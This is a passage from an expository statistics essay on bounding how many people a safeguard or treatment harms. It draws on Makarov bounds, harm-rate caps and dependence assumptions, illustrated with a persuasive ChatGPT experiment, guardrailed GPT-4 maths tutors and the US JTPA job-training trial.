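A provider choosing between existing options could maximise the average outcome while keeping the share of users harmed below a fixed limit. *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates* (Wu, Jiang and Luo, 2025) motivates this approach with the drug mentioned earlier, which helps 80% of one group and harms 20%, but helps 60% of another and harms nobody in it.

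They prove that, if the harm rates are known, the best policy under a cap treats a group only when the share helped is more than a certain multiple of the share harmed. A stricter cap raises this multiple, which plays the same role as the weight w in the crisis-message example. The group in which the drug helps 80% and harms 20% passes the test if the multiple is below 4, and the group in which it harms nobody always passes.

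However, a trial may not be able to tell the two groups apart. Suppose that, in the group where the drug harms nobody, 20% of patients recover with or without it and 20% never recover. Then 20% recover without the drug and 80% recover with it, exactly as in the other group. The trial shows only that the drug harms between 0 and 20% of each group. If instead the 40% of patients the drug doesn't affect never recover, nobody in that group recovers without the drug, so the trial rules out harm there.

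Wu, Jiang and Luo offer three ways of applying a cap when only bounds are available:

- Assume the worst case, by using the upper limit for each group.
- Require the worst-case harm to stay below the cap with high probability.
- Ask experts how strongly the two outcomes are correlated, which usually gives a lower upper limit.

They think the first two may be too cautious, because the worst case arises only in extreme circumstances. Even assuming that the correlation is positive can lower the upper limit considerably. Li and co-authors made a similar assumption in their 2023 method for capping harm. *Learning Treatment Allocations with Risk Control Under Partial Identifiability* (2025) objects that nobody can check this assumption. In *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026), Jin and Egami simulated data in which the assumption was false, and the 2023 method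 greatly exceeded its harm limit.

A provider that uses the worst case can rank groups by their average gain divided by their worst-case harm, then treat them in that order until it reaches the cap. *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (Scauda, Freidling and Zhao, 2026) shows that a similar ranking is often optimal when there are more than two options. In one of its examples, the best change for one group raises the success rate from 15% to 65%, and the best change for another raises it from 55% to 95%. The first gain is larger, but the change could harm up to 15% of that group, compared with 5% of the other. The second group takes priority because its gain per unit of worst-case harm is 8, compared with about 3.3 for the first.

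In the two-group safeguard example, group A does worse on average with the safeguard and never gets it. Giving it to all of group B could harm up to 5% of users. If the cap is 3%, the provider can give it to a random 60% of group B. The cap lowers the share of all users who do well from 85% to 79%, even though the harm it limits may not exist.

Scauda and colleagues accept that some harm is often unavoidable and use the cap to set priorities. They discuss a much-debated example by Mueller and Pearl, in which a treatment lowers the death rate by 28 percentage points among both women and men. It harms no women, but among men it saves 49% and kills 21%. Scauda and colleagues think women should clearly come first when the treatment is scarce. They find it much harder to say whether doctors should withhold it from men when there is enough for everybody. The example also relies on an additional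 non-experimental dataset to determine the exact harm rates, which they say is rarely possible in practice.

### A cap on a persuasive chatbot

Jin and Egami apply a harm cap to an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Participants described a theory they believed and rated their belief in it. The chatbot then argued against the theory with some of them, while the others had a neutral conversation. Jin and Egami count a final rating below 50 as a good outcome. The chatbot harms a person if they would end up below 50 after the neutral conversation but not after the persuasive one.

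Their method first ranks people by predicted gain relative to worst-case harm. To decide whether a new person should get the persuasive chatbot, it counts the people in a separate sample from the trial who rank at least as high as the new person but whose result is compatible with harm, such as those who had the persuasive conversation and still rated their belief at 50 or more. The new person gets the chatbot if the count plus one is at most 2.5% of the sample size plus one. To keep the count from being needlessly high, the method uses treated people where their results give the tighter upper limit, and untreated people elsewhere.

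This keeps the chance of harming a new person from the same population at or below 2.5%, even if the sample is small and the predictions are poor. The guarantee holds on average over the whole population, so the risk could be higher in some groups. Jin and Egami suggest using a separate sample for each group that needs its own guarantee.

They tested the method on 667 participants whose data they had not used to build it:

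| Who gets the persuasive chatbot | Number treated | Estimated upper limit on share harmed | Estimated share rating belief below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 10.0% |
| Everybody | 667 | 3.9% | 27.4% |
| Capped, aiming for the best average outcome | 605 | 2.5% | 25.4% |
| Capped, aiming to treat as many as possible | 615 | 2.1% | 25.0% |

Covariates helped much more here than in the French trial. They lower the upper limit for treating everybody from 10.0%, the share who rated their belief below 50 after the neutral conversation, to 3.9%. This is probably mainly because people's initial belief predicts their final belief well. Few firm believers change their minds after a neutral conversation, so the persuasive chatbot can harm few of them.

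Jin and Egami say that treating everybody violates the 2.5% limit. It does in the worst case, but it might harm nobody. By the estimates, the cap that aims for the best average outcome reduces the most people who could be harmed from about 26 to 16, and leaves about 13 fewer people with a rating below 50. Even if the worst case is true, the cap is worthwhile only for someone who counts each person harmed as heavily as roughly 2.4 people helped. The estimates are imprecise, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points on the 3.9% figure.

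Like the cutoff for visits on Nextdoor, the cutoff at 50 misses some possible harm. For example, it misses any harm to someone who would give a rating of 60 after the neutral conversation but 95 after the persuasive one.

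## An AI tutor with and without guardrails: bounds for graded outcomes

Reducing exam scores to pass or fail can hide harm, as the cutoff at 50 did in the conspiracy-theory experiment. For graded outcomes such as exam scores, statisticians use the Makarov bounds, which compare the results with and without a safeguard at every possible cutoff. These bounds count every loss, however small, so they usually leave a very wide range for the share of users harmed, as an experiment with AI tutors at a Turkish high school shows.

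### The experiment

In autumn 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested two AI maths tutors on nearly 1,000 students (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025). Both tutors ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. One was a plain chatbot instructed to help the student solve the problem. The other had guardrails. It was instructed to give hints but never the full solution, and its instructions included the correct answer and a list of common mistakes, both written by teachers.

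An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the design. Students attended four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's maths. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised with the chatbot, the guardrailed tutor or only their books, and then everybody took an exam without help. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. The researchers randomised classrooms, not individual students, and each class kept the same arrangement for all four sessions. The main analysis leaves out honours classes, because the school did not fill those at random. That left 839 students, of whom 242 had the plain chatbot, 277 had the guardrailed tutor and 320 had neither.

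| Average score out of 100 | Books only | Plain chatbot | Guardrailed tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with help | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 |
| Exam, without help | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |

The figure for each tutor is the books-only average plus that tutor's estimated effect, adjusted for previous grades, teacher, grader and similar factors. The paper's headline finding is that students who had practised with the plain chatbot did 17% worse on the exam than students who had used only books. For someone who has already decided to offer an AI tutor, the safeguard is the guardrails, so the relevant comparison is between the two tutors. The guardrails raised exam scores by about 5 points.

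That estimate is rather uncertain. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* and found a 95% confidence interval of 0.3 to 9.7 points for the difference between the tutors. They also found that the evidence of harm from the plain chatbot, compared with books only, does not hold up under methods suited to a small number of classrooms. A simple comparison of raw scores, which Bastani and colleagues planned in advance, gives a difference of only 2.8 points between the tutors.

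The guardrails also combine two changes, giving the chatbot the correct solutions and having it refuse to hand them over. The plain chatbot was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for the answers to the practice problems, so the supplied solutions may have helped as well as the refusal. Bastani and colleagues think copying was the bigger problem, partly because the chatbot's logical errors on a practice problem didn't noticeably affect results on the matching exam problem. A newer model would make far fewer errors, so the supplied solutions would probably matter less today.

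The guardrails might hurt some students, such as those who learn well from a complete worked solution and give up when they get only hints. Bastani and colleagues found little sign that the tutors' effects on exam scores varied with previous grades, private tuition or study time, but those tests compare group averages, which can hide harm to individuals. Asking the students would not settle the question either. Those with the guardrailed tutor believed they had done better on the exam than the books-only group did, although they hadn't, and those with the plain chatbot did worse without noticing.

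### From one cutoff to all of them

The Makarov bounds follow from the yes-or-no formula. Let F1(c) be the share of students who would score c or less with the safeguard, and F0(c) the share who would do so without it.

1. Choose a cutoff, say 40 points. If more students score 40 or less with the safeguard than without it, the safeguard must have pulled at least the difference, F1(40) − F0(40), down across the cutoff. All of those students are harmed.
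2. The same reasoning works at every cutoff, so the share harmed is at least the largest difference of this kind.
3. If fewer students score 40 or less with the safeguard, it must have lifted at least F0(40) − F1(40) over the cutoff. Those students are helped, so they can't be among the harmed.
4. The share harmed is therefore at most 100% minus the largest difference of that kind.

In symbols:

max over c of [F1(c) − F0(c)] ≤ share harmed ≤ 1 − max over c of [F0(c) − F1(c)]

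Neither maximum can be negative, because both F1 and F0 are zero at a cutoff below every possible score. The upper limit is looser than the one for yes-or-no outcomes because a student can lose points without crossing a given cutoff.

The formula can also bound the share of students who lose more than a given number of points. A student loses more than 10 points if their score with the safeguard, plus 10, is still below their score without it. So we add 10 to every score in the safeguard group and apply the formula again. Repeating this for gains and losses of every size bounds the whole distribution of individual effects, and inverting those bounds gives bounds on any quantile of the effects.

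The problem goes back to Andrey Kolmogorov, who asked how far the distributions of two variables restrict the distribution of their sum. G. D. Makarov and Ludger Rüschendorf solved it independently in 1982. Zhang and Richardson (2025) trace the later work in *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables*. In 1987 Frank and colleagues gave a new proof using copulas, which are functions that describe the dependence between two variables separately from their individual distributions. The proof starts from the Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds and constructs couplings that reach the limits on the sum's distribution. Williamson and Downs extended the result to differences, products and quotients in 1990, and Fan and Park applied the version for differences to individual effects in 2010.

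### A rise of 0.2 standard deviations

Suppose scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with the same spread in both groups, and the safeguard raises the mean by 0.2 standard deviations, which most people would call a small effect. Fewer students fall below any given cutoff with the safeguard than without it, so the lower limit on the share harmed is zero. The two distributions are furthest apart halfway between the two means, where 54% of students fall below the cutoff without the safeguard and 46% do with it. The difference is 8 percentage points, so the share harmed can be anything from 0 to 92%.

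Of the two extreme couplings, only perfect positive dependence gives an end of this range. Under it, every student keeps the same rank, so everyone gains exactly 0.2 standard deviations and nobody is harmed. Perfect negative dependence reverses the ranks, so the best student without the safeguard becomes the worst with it. This harms only 46% of students, which is below the upper end of the range, because a weak student rises for every good student who falls.

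The coupling that harms the most students gives big gains to a few and small losses to the rest. It moves the 8% who would do worst without the safeguard into the top 8% with it, and everyone else drops eight percentile points. Near the middle, where scores are dense, that drop equals almost exactly 0.2 standard deviations, which only just cancels the general rise. Further out, scores are sparser, so the same drop in rank lowers the score by more. All of the other 92% therefore score lower than they would have without the safeguard. They lose only about 0.12 standard deviations on average, while the 8% gain almost 4.

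| Rise in the mean, in standard deviations | Share harmed if outcomes are independent | Share harmed under perfect negative dependence | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47% | 48% | 96% |
| 0.2 | 44% | 46% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 40% | 80% |
| 1 | 24% | 31% | 62% |
| 2 | 8% | 16% | 32% |

In this setting, the upper limit is always twice the figure for perfect negative dependence. Even a safeguard that raises average scores by one standard deviation, a very large effect in a school, could in principle leave most students worse off.

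If only losses of more than half a standard deviation count as harm, the upper limit for the 0.2 example falls from 92% to 73%, which is still very high. But the two limits come from different couplings. In the coupling that harms 92% of students, only about 5% lose more than half a standard deviation. Zhang and Richardson distinguish between limits that are best possible at each point and limits that a single joint distribution reaches at every point. The Makarov bounds are always the first kind but need not be the second, so it would be a mistake to treat 92% and 73% as describing the same school.

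The lower limit is zero only because the two spreads are equal. If the safeguard also widened the spread of scores by 20%, more students would score very low with it than without it, despite the higher mean. The safeguard would then have to harm at least 1.2% of students.

### What the exam scores allow

The published results give averages and a spread but not the full distributions, so applying the bounds to the tutors requires assuming their shape. The calculations below assume normal distributions with the spread of the books-only group, 27.7 points for the exam and 28.7 for practice. Equal spreads are plausible for the exam, since Bastani and colleagues found no significant effect of either tutor on how unequal exam scores were within classes. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) puts the exam effects at −0.19 standard deviations for the plain chatbot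 and −0.01 for the guardrailed tutor, relative to students without AI. The guardrails therefore raise the average exam score by about 0.18 standard deviations compared with the plain chatbot, close to the 0.2 example.

| Estimate of what the guardrails add | Points | Standard deviations | Upper limit on share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam, adjusted estimate | 5.0 | 0.18 | 93% |
| Exam, raw scores | 2.8 | 0.10 | 96% |
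| Exam, low end of confidence interval | 0.3 | 0.01 | nearly 100% |
| Exam, high end of confidence interval | 9.7 | 0.35 | 86% |
| Practice, adjusted estimate | 22.4 | 0.78 | 70% |

The lower limit is zero in every row. If the adjusted exam estimate is right, the guardrails must help at least 7% of students, but we can learn very little else from the trial about how many they help or harm.

The normal assumption can't be exactly right, because with a mean of 26.7 and a standard deviation of 27.7, it would put about 17% of the plain chatbot group below zero, the lowest possible score. If those students actually scored zero, the upper limit would fall from 93% to 83%, because nobody who would get zero with the plain chatbot can do worse with the guardrailed tutor. The full set of scores would show how many students scored zero, so it would be a better starting point for anyone using these bounds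 in practice.

Covariates lower the limit only from 93% to 91%. Previous grades strongly predict exam results, and together with the other adjustments they account for about 39% of the variation in scores. Among students alike on all these factors, the standard deviation would be roughly 22 points instead of 28, so a 5-point gain would be about 0.23 standard deviations. The 91% comes from applying the normal formula within each such group and averaging, as Kallus does for yes-or-no outcomes. Covariates helped much more in the conspiracy-theory experiment because few people there could have been harmed at all, whereas here almost any student could lose a few points.

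The upper bound on harm would be much lower if the school cared only about whether students reached a pass mark of 50 points. Under the same normal distributions, 20% would pass after using the plain chatbot and 25% after using the guardrailed tutor. At most 20% could then be harmed, because only students who would pass with the plain chatbot could fail because of the guardrails. The 93% bound counts students who would score lower by any amount, so neither figure is more correct. A school that worries about students failing could reasonably use the pass mark, although most of its students score below 50 with either tool.

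Like the upper limits for yes-or-no outcomes, 93% is a worst case, so it isn't by itself a reason to switch the guardrails off. It could only happen if the students who learn least with the plain chatbot became the best with the guardrailed one, while nearly everyone else did slightly worse.

### Grades with a few levels

Zero scores are an example of ties, which matter more when an outcome has only a few levels, such as letter grades or a five-point satisfaction scale. On a fine scale, almost nobody has exactly the same outcome with and without the safeguard, so a student who isn't helped is harmed. With three grades, many students may get the same grade either way. Here is an invented example:

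| | Fail | Pass | Merit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without safeguard | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| With safeguard | 20% | 40% | 40% |

The formula for fine scales gives an upper limit of 90% for the share harmed, since at least 10% of students must move up, but that 90% includes students whose grade stays the same. To leave them out, we can use the fact that a student who would get a pass or less without the safeguard and a pass or more with it can't be harmed. Without the safeguard, 70% get a pass or less, and with it 80% get a pass or more, so at least 50% of students must be in both groups, and the safeguard harms at most 50%. The same calculation for the other two grades gives weaker limits, so the upper limit is 50%.

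Fan and Park's older formula has a separate problem with ties. In this example, it puts the lower limit on the share of students who are not helped at zero, which would mean the safeguard might help everybody. But the 30% who would get a merit anyway have no higher grade to move up to, so the true maximum is 70%. The formula subtracts the share who would score c or less without the safeguard, when it should subtract only the share who would score strictly less than c. The two shares are equal on a continuous scale, which may be why the error persisted for so long. In the crisis-message trial, the same formula gives a maximum of 100% of users helped, when the correct maximum is 30%.

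Zhang and Richardson trace the mistake to Williamson and Downs and suggest that inconsistent conventions contributed to it. Some authors define a distribution function as the probability of a value below z, others as the probability of a value of z or below, and limits copied from one convention to the other can stop being sharp. The older limits are then still valid but wider than necessary. In their paper on individual effects, Zhang and Richardson also derive sharp limits on the share of people with each exact effect, such as moving up exactly one grade.

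### Predicting the effect on one student

A teacher might want a range for the guardrails' effect on a particular student. A 95% prediction interval contains the individual effect for at least 95% of students. This is much more demanding than a confidence interval for the average effect, which in this trial runs from 0.3 to 9.7 points.

Zhang and Richardson give a simple recipe for an interval that is valid under every coupling. It uses one range that contains 97.5% of scores with the safeguard and another that contains 97.5% of scores without it. At most 5% of students can fall outside either range. For everyone else, the effect is at least the bottom of the first range minus the top of the second, and at most the top of the first minus the bottom of the second. With impossible negative scores set to zero, the ranges are 0 to 86 points for the tutor with guardrails and 0 to 81 points for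 the tutor without them. The effect of the guardrails is therefore between −81 and 86 points for at least 95% of students.

This method is cautious, but no other valid method could give a much narrower interval. Zhang and Richardson show that any interval valid under every coupling must include certain points, such as the 95th percentile with the safeguard minus the 5th percentile without it. This is because some coupling could pair the top students in one distribution with the bottom students in the other. For the tutors, every valid interval must run from at least about −72 to 77 points.

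The position is even worse without randomisation. In *Impossibility of Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Individual Treatment Effects*, Tao, Zhou and Yang (2026) prove that any method that guarantees, say, 95% coverage for every distribution of outcomes must produce intervals of infinite expected length. They make two standard assumptions: people with the same covariates get the treatment independently of their potential outcomes, and everybody has some chance of getting it and some chance of not getting it.

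The main idea of the proof is to fill in each person's unobserved outcome so that every individual effect equals some chosen number, such as 1,000. The observed data don't change, so the method produces the same interval, which must usually include 1,000 for the method's coverage guarantee to hold in this invented population. The same is true for every other number. The invented population may violate the assumption about how people get the treatment, but when a covariate is continuous, no two people share exactly the same value, and a finite sample can't reliably reveal the violation. A further argument shows that the interval's expected length is infinite even without covariates.

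This trick fails in a randomised trial with known chances of assignment. If the guardrails had added exactly 40 points to every student's score, the two groups' averages would have differed by about 40 points, and they didn't. Tao and colleagues accept that a 2021 method by Lei and Candès gives valid intervals when the chances of assignment are known. Exam scores also have a fixed scale, so an interval from −100 to 100 is always valid, but uninformative. The impossibility result matters mainly for a provider that only has records of users who chose their own setting.

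Tao and colleagues also show that informally applying a study's intervals to new people can easily go wrong. One outcome is already known for someone in a trial, so only the other needs predicting, but both are unknown for a new person. In their example, intervals that correctly cover 90% of the people in a study cover only about 75% of new people, however large the study.

Shorter intervals require stronger assumptions. Tao and colleagues offer a method that assumes the two potential outcomes are independent among people with the same covariates, and that the errors in predicting each outcome don't depend on those covariates. It uses one part of the data to estimate the average effect for each kind of person. In the other part, it randomly pairs the prediction errors of treated and untreated people to estimate how widely individual effects vary around that average. If the errors are normal,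 with the 22-point spread left after adjustment, the interval for a typical student in the tutor trial would be about −55 to 65 points. That is narrower than the range that holds however the two outcomes are related, but a teacher still couldn't tell whether the guardrails would help the student. Independence is also hard to believe here, since a student who is unusually motivated or slept well would probably do better with either tutor. If so, the true effects vary less than the interval implies, though the trial can't show by how much.

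## US job training: what assumptions about dependence add

Tao and colleagues' method for shortening prediction intervals assumes that the two potential outcomes are independent among similar people. Many other assumptions about their dependence are possible, and a trial usually can't show which is right. Economists have compared several of these assumptions using a large US job training experiment. Depending on the assumption, the estimated share of female applicants harmed by the training ranged from zero to nearly half.

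### The experiment

The Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) paid for classroom courses, on-the-job training at private firms and help with looking for work. Between November 1987 and September 1989, 16 training centres randomly assigned 20,601 applicants to either a training group, which could use these services, or a control group, which could not use them for 18 months. Interviewers later asked both groups about their earnings. About a third of the women in the training group said they had never taken part, so the results measure the effect of offering the service, as in the French counselling trial.

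Heckman, Smith and Clements (1997), in *Making The Most Out Of Programme Evaluations and Social Experiments*, used the experiment to study how much individual effects vary. They learned little about this from the classical inequalities, so they added assumptions. Heckman (1999), in *Accounting for Heterogeneity, Diversity and General Equilibrium in Evaluating Social Programs*, reports the results for adult women, whose earnings rose by about $600 on average over 18 months.

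The calculation divides each group's earnings into percentiles, then pairs each percentile in one group with a percentile in the other. The 90th percentile with training is paired with the 90th without it if ranks are perfectly preserved, and with the 10th if they are perfectly reversed. For cases in between, the economists drew 50 random pairings with a chosen Kendall rank correlation, which is 1 if every two women would be in the same order with and without training, and −1 if every two would swap places.

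| Assumed rank correlation | 5% quantile of effects | 25% quantile | Median | Standard deviation of effects | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $572 | $864 | $1,858 | 0% |
| 0.95 | $0 | $126 | $616 | $6,006 | 4% |
| 0 | −$18,099 | −$6,043 | $0 | $12,879 | 46% |
| −1 | −$22,350 | −$11,755 | $580 | $16,432 | 48% |

The last column is 100% minus the share that Heckman lists as gaining, which seems to include women whose earnings did not change.

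Suppose a cautious official approves the training only if the 25% quantile of individual effects is above zero. The official would approve it at a rank correlation of 1 and reject it at 0. At 0.95, the quantile is $126 with a standard error of $125, so even a correlation slightly below 1 leaves the decision in doubt.

Heckman concludes that most women benefit whatever the rank correlation. That is roughly true of the four rows, but rank correlation describes only one feature of a coupling, and other couplings can harm more people than reversing the ranks does. Heckman also wrote that the share who gain could not be bounded because the classical inequalities don't apply to it, but the Makarov bounds do apply. The table implies that earnings had a standard deviation of about $9,000, so the average gain was about 0.07 standard deviations. If earnings were normally distributed, the training could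 have harmed up to 97% of the women. The real limit is lower, since women who would have earned nothing without training had no earnings to lose, but the results in the table don't establish that the limit is below half.

The data do rule out the possibility that every woman gained the same amount. The spread of effects is smallest when ranks are preserved, and Heckman puts the smallest standard deviation compatible with the data at $675, which is more than the average gain. (The table has $1,858 for the same case, probably because it relies on percentiles and not on the full data.)

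Some of the other couplings are hard to believe, although the experiment can't exclude them. If the two outcomes were independent, a quarter of the women would have lost more than $6,000, but Heckman puts their average income without the training at about $7,200. Clements, Heckman and Smith (1994), in *Making the Most Out Of Social Experiments*, an earlier version of the 1997 paper, say that only strong positive dependence gives plausible results. They also have a reason to expect it, because people chose to apply. If people apply when they expect to gain, the two outcomes can be positively related among applicants even if they are unrelated in the wider population. This reason doesn't carry over to a safeguard that a provider switches on without asking anybody.

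A woman who knows only the distributions of earnings with and without training, and not where she would fall in either, can choose without knowing the dependence between them. Heckman tested whether anyone in this position who dislikes risk should prefer the training, and for adult women the answer was yes at every earnings level. So it was reasonable for them to apply, but this doesn't show how many ended up worse off.

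### Four assumptions in ordinary terms

One possible assumption is that **nobody is harmed**, which economists call monotone treatment response. In the crisis-message trial, only the no-harm table satisfies it. A provider can't use this assumption to find the share of users harmed, because it sets that share to zero, but it can help with other questions, such as how many users gain a lot. In *Partial Identification of Distributional Parameters in Triangular Systems*, Kim (2018) finds that it substantially narrows the bounds on the distribution of effects.

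A trial can refute this assumption but can't confirm it. In the French trial, Kallus's lower limits on the share harmed were above zero, so the assumption fails there. For a safeguard, the assumption is most believable when the outcome is narrow. A filter is unlikely to increase the number of offensive posts a member sees, but it could easily make the site less interesting to some members.

**Rank invariance** assumes that a safeguard can change everyone's outcome but not their order. Each user's effect is then the difference between the outcome distributions with and without the safeguard at that user's rank, so we can calculate the exact share harmed from the trial. Some users may still be harmed. For example, if the lowest scores are lower with the safeguard than without it, the weakest students do worse because of it.

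Rank invariance is a very strong assumption because it doesn't allow even two people to swap ranks, as Callaway (2020) points out in *Bounds on Distributional Treatment Effect Parameters using Panel Data*. With the AI tutors, the assumption fails if one student learns better from hints and a slightly stronger classmate learns better from complete solutions.

*Policy Learning with Distributional Welfare* (Cui and Han, 2025) points out that a difference in quantiles is generally not a quantile of individual effects, even if ranks are preserved. Suppose a safeguard adds 10 points to the scores of the weakest third of students, takes 5 from the middle third and adds 2 to the top third, without changing anyone's rank. The difference between the 20% quantiles of scores with and without the safeguard is 10 points, because students at that rank gain 10. But the 20% quantile of individual effects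 is −5, because the middle third of students lose 5 points and nobody loses more.

**Better-off users tend to be better off either way.** This is positive dependence. In its simplest form, the chance that both outcomes are low is at least as high as it would be if they were independent:

P(Y1 ≤ a and Y0 ≤ b) ≥ P(Y1 ≤ a) × P(Y0 ≤ b), for all a and b

Cui and Han label this condition PD(i) but print it with the inequality reversed, so it describes outcomes that tend to move in opposite directions. Kim states it correctly. The misprint shouldn't affect Cui and Han's results, which use a stronger condition.

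In the crisis-message trial, assuming positive dependence lowers the upper limit on the share harmed from 25% to 17.5%, the figure under independence. But with graded outcomes, Kim finds that this simple form of the assumption doesn't narrow the bounds on the distribution of effects at all. In the earlier example, a safeguard raises average scores by 0.2 standard deviations but could harm 92% of students. This could happen if 8% of students rose from below the middle of the scale to above it while everyone else lost a fraction of a point. Students' scores with and without the safeguard would still be closely related, so assuming positive dependence doesn't rule this case out.

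The stronger condition, called stochastic increasingness, is that the higher a user would score without the safeguard, the higher that user's chance of exceeding any given score with it. This rules out the pattern above, in which the weakest students are more likely than middling ones to end up in the top half.

Cui and Han justify positive dependence with a model in which a single factor, such as underlying health, raises both outcomes. Taken literally, this model gives everyone the same rank in both outcomes, apart from ties, which is a much stronger assumption than they need. Kim's version is more realistic because each outcome also depends on a factor of its own. If the shared factor is motivation, an applicant who would earn more than another with training is likely, but not certain, to earn more without it too.

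Positive dependence would fail if a safeguard helped the users who would otherwise do worst and hindered those who would otherwise do best, strongly enough to reverse their order. A restricted mode might do this by protecting beginners from serious mistakes while stopping experts from doing their work.

**The effect is unrelated to the baseline.** If how much users gain or lose doesn't depend on how they would have done without the safeguard, Y1 is the sum of Y0 and an independent effect. Deconvolution can then recover the distribution of effects from the distributions of Y1 and Y0. The variance of the effects is the variance of Y1 minus the variance of Y0.

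For the women in the JTPA experiment, Heckman reports that deconvolution gives a standard deviation of $1,675 for the training's effect and implies that the training harmed about 43% of them. Assuming that ranks are preserved gives a similar standard deviation, $1,858, but implies that the training harmed nobody. The implied correlation between earnings with and without training is also nearly the same, at 0.98 with deconvolution and 0.99 with ranks preserved. So even a very good estimate of the correlation between the two outcomes might not show whether a safeguard harms almost nobody or almost half of its users.

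The 43% can't be taken literally, though. Some women would have earned nothing without training, so they could not have lost earnings from it. If effects are unrelated to baseline earnings, as assumed, nobody else could have lost either. The assumption was even less suitable for men and young people. Their earnings varied less with training than without it, so the effects would need a negative variance, which is impossible. Heckman also cites tests on the same data suggesting that people applied partly because of what they expected to gain, and he prefers a model that allows for this.

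Many safeguards have the same problem because their outcomes have a floor or a ceiling. With a yes-or-no outcome, a safeguard can't harm a user who would do badly without it or help one who would do well without it. So the effect can be unrelated to the baseline only if the safeguard affects nobody.

### Six workers

Cui and Han reanalysed JTPA data on 9,223 adults, with 6,133 in the training group and 3,090 in the comparison group. They estimated separate distributions of 30-month earnings for workers who differed in sex, education and previous earnings. They then bounded the 25% quantile of individual effects for each kind of worker, with and without assuming stochastic increasingness. Their rule offers training if the range extends further above zero than below it. The table shows their six example workers. The effects are probably in tens of thousands of dollars, the unit they use for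 previous earnings.

| Worker | Range, no assumption | Train? | Range, positive dependence | Train? | Second range inside first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 317237 | −14.27 to 0.69 | No | −1.44 to 0.83 | No | No |
| 310493 | −8.07 to 0.40 | No | −0.37 to 0.45 | Yes | No |
| 302861 | −7.17 to 3.69 | No | 0.13 to 0.44 | Yes | Yes |
| 302890 | −2.50 to 6.75 | Yes | −2.23 to −0.02 | No | Yes |
| 305160 | −5.88 to −4.44 | No | −3.09 to −2.48 | No | No |
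| 303890 | 3.70 to 15.12 | Yes | −3.21 to −1.19 | No | No |

Assuming positive dependence reverses four of the six decisions, but some of these reversals are unreliable. The assumption can only remove couplings, so the range with it should lie inside the range without it. It does only for workers 302861 and 302890. For 317237 and 310493, the upper limit rises slightly when it should fall or stay the same. For 305160 and 303890, the two ranges don't overlap.

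This isn't evidence against positive dependence, because the range without assumptions should cover every coupling, whether or not the outcomes are positively related. The cause must be error in estimating or computing the ranges. Cui and Han use kernel regression, which estimates each worker's earnings distribution from the earnings of similar workers and can be imprecise when there are few of them. Numerical approximation may also contribute, since they list an upper limit of 27.33 with the assumption and 26.69 without it for one simulated group whose true distributions are known.

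The most striking reversal, for worker 303890, is therefore not evidence about the assumption's usefulness. The reversals for workers 302861 and 302890 are more credible, but both narrower ranges end close to zero, and the table has no margins of error.

In Cui and Han's simulations, it is possible to check the decisions against the truth. They drew 200 samples of 1,000 people from each of several invented populations and counted how often the rule made the right choice:

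| Invented population | Correlation between outcomes | Correct decisions, no assumption | Correct decisions, assuming positive dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup 7 | 0.5 | 31.5% | 100% |
| Subgroup 4 | 0.1 | 20% | 0% |
| Subgroup 6 | −0.5 | 86% | 6.5% |

Assuming positive dependence when it is false can make decisions much worse, as in subgroup 6. In subgroup 4, the assumption is true but still makes decisions worse. The true quantile is −0.23, so the treatment is slightly harmful by this criterion, but the assumption narrows the range to between −0.68 and 2.54, and the rule always recommends treatment. Narrowing a range can move its midpoint further from the true value, even though the range as a whole is closer to it.

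### Extra data in place of assumptions

Asking people whether a programme helped them is inexpensive but not very informative. Of the women who took JTPA training, 65% said it had helped them get a job or do better at one. But 67% of the young men said the same, even though Heckman reports that access to the programme lowered young men's earnings on average.

Records of the same people from earlier periods are more promising. Callaway studied workers who lost their jobs during the Great Recession. Their 2011 earnings were, on average, 34% lower than they would have been if they had kept their jobs. We don't know what each worker would have earned in that case, but we do have records of what they earned before. If people keep much the same earnings rank from one period to the next, their past earnings are a good stand-in for the missing outcome.

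The data show how workers' earnings after losing a job relate to their own earlier earnings. To connect the earlier earnings to the missing outcome, Callaway assumes that, without the job losses, the dependence between one period's earnings and the next would have stayed as it was in previous periods. These two links together limit how the actual and missing outcomes can be related:

| | Without earlier earnings | With earlier earnings |
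|---|---|---|
| Loss at the 10% quantile of effects | 26 to 96% of earnings | 46 to 89% of earnings |
| Share who earned more after losing their job | 0 to 81% | at least 10% |

By these estimates, losing a job raises earnings for at least one worker in ten, so the seemingly safe assumption that it never raises anyone's earnings would be wrong.

Callaway's method replaces an assumption about the two potential outcomes with one about stability over time, which researchers can partly check if they have records from more periods. A randomised trial of a safeguard does not need even this assumption, because the users without the safeguard show how past outcomes relate to present ones. The provider can therefore treat past outcomes as covariates, as Kallus does with age or education. Nextdoor knew how often each member had visited in the month before its trials, and those records could narrow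 the range for visits considerably. Past records would probably help less with something that fluctuates, such as how a distressed user feels a week later.

Records of users who chose for themselves can also narrow the range once a trial has established the marginal distributions. *Sharp Fréchet–Hoeffding Bounds under Selectively Incomplete Observation* proves this without any assumption about why people chose as they did. Suppose that the provider in the crisis-message example later lets users decide whether to see the message, and that half of them accept it. The figures are again invented:

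| | Users | Well with message | Well without message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the message | 50 | 45 (recorded) | 30 (by subtraction) |
| Declined it | 50 | 30 (by subtraction) | 40 (recorded) |
| Everyone | 100 | 75 (from the trial) | 70 (from the trial) |

The provider never sees how the users who declined the message would have done with it. But the trial shows that 75 of 100 users would be well if everybody saw it, and 45 of those accepted it, so the other 30 must have declined. Since 40 of the users who declined are well without the message, showing it to them would harm at least 10. This narrows the range for the share harmed from 0–25% to 10–25%. The records also show that 85 users are well when they can choose, more than if everybody or nobody saw the message.

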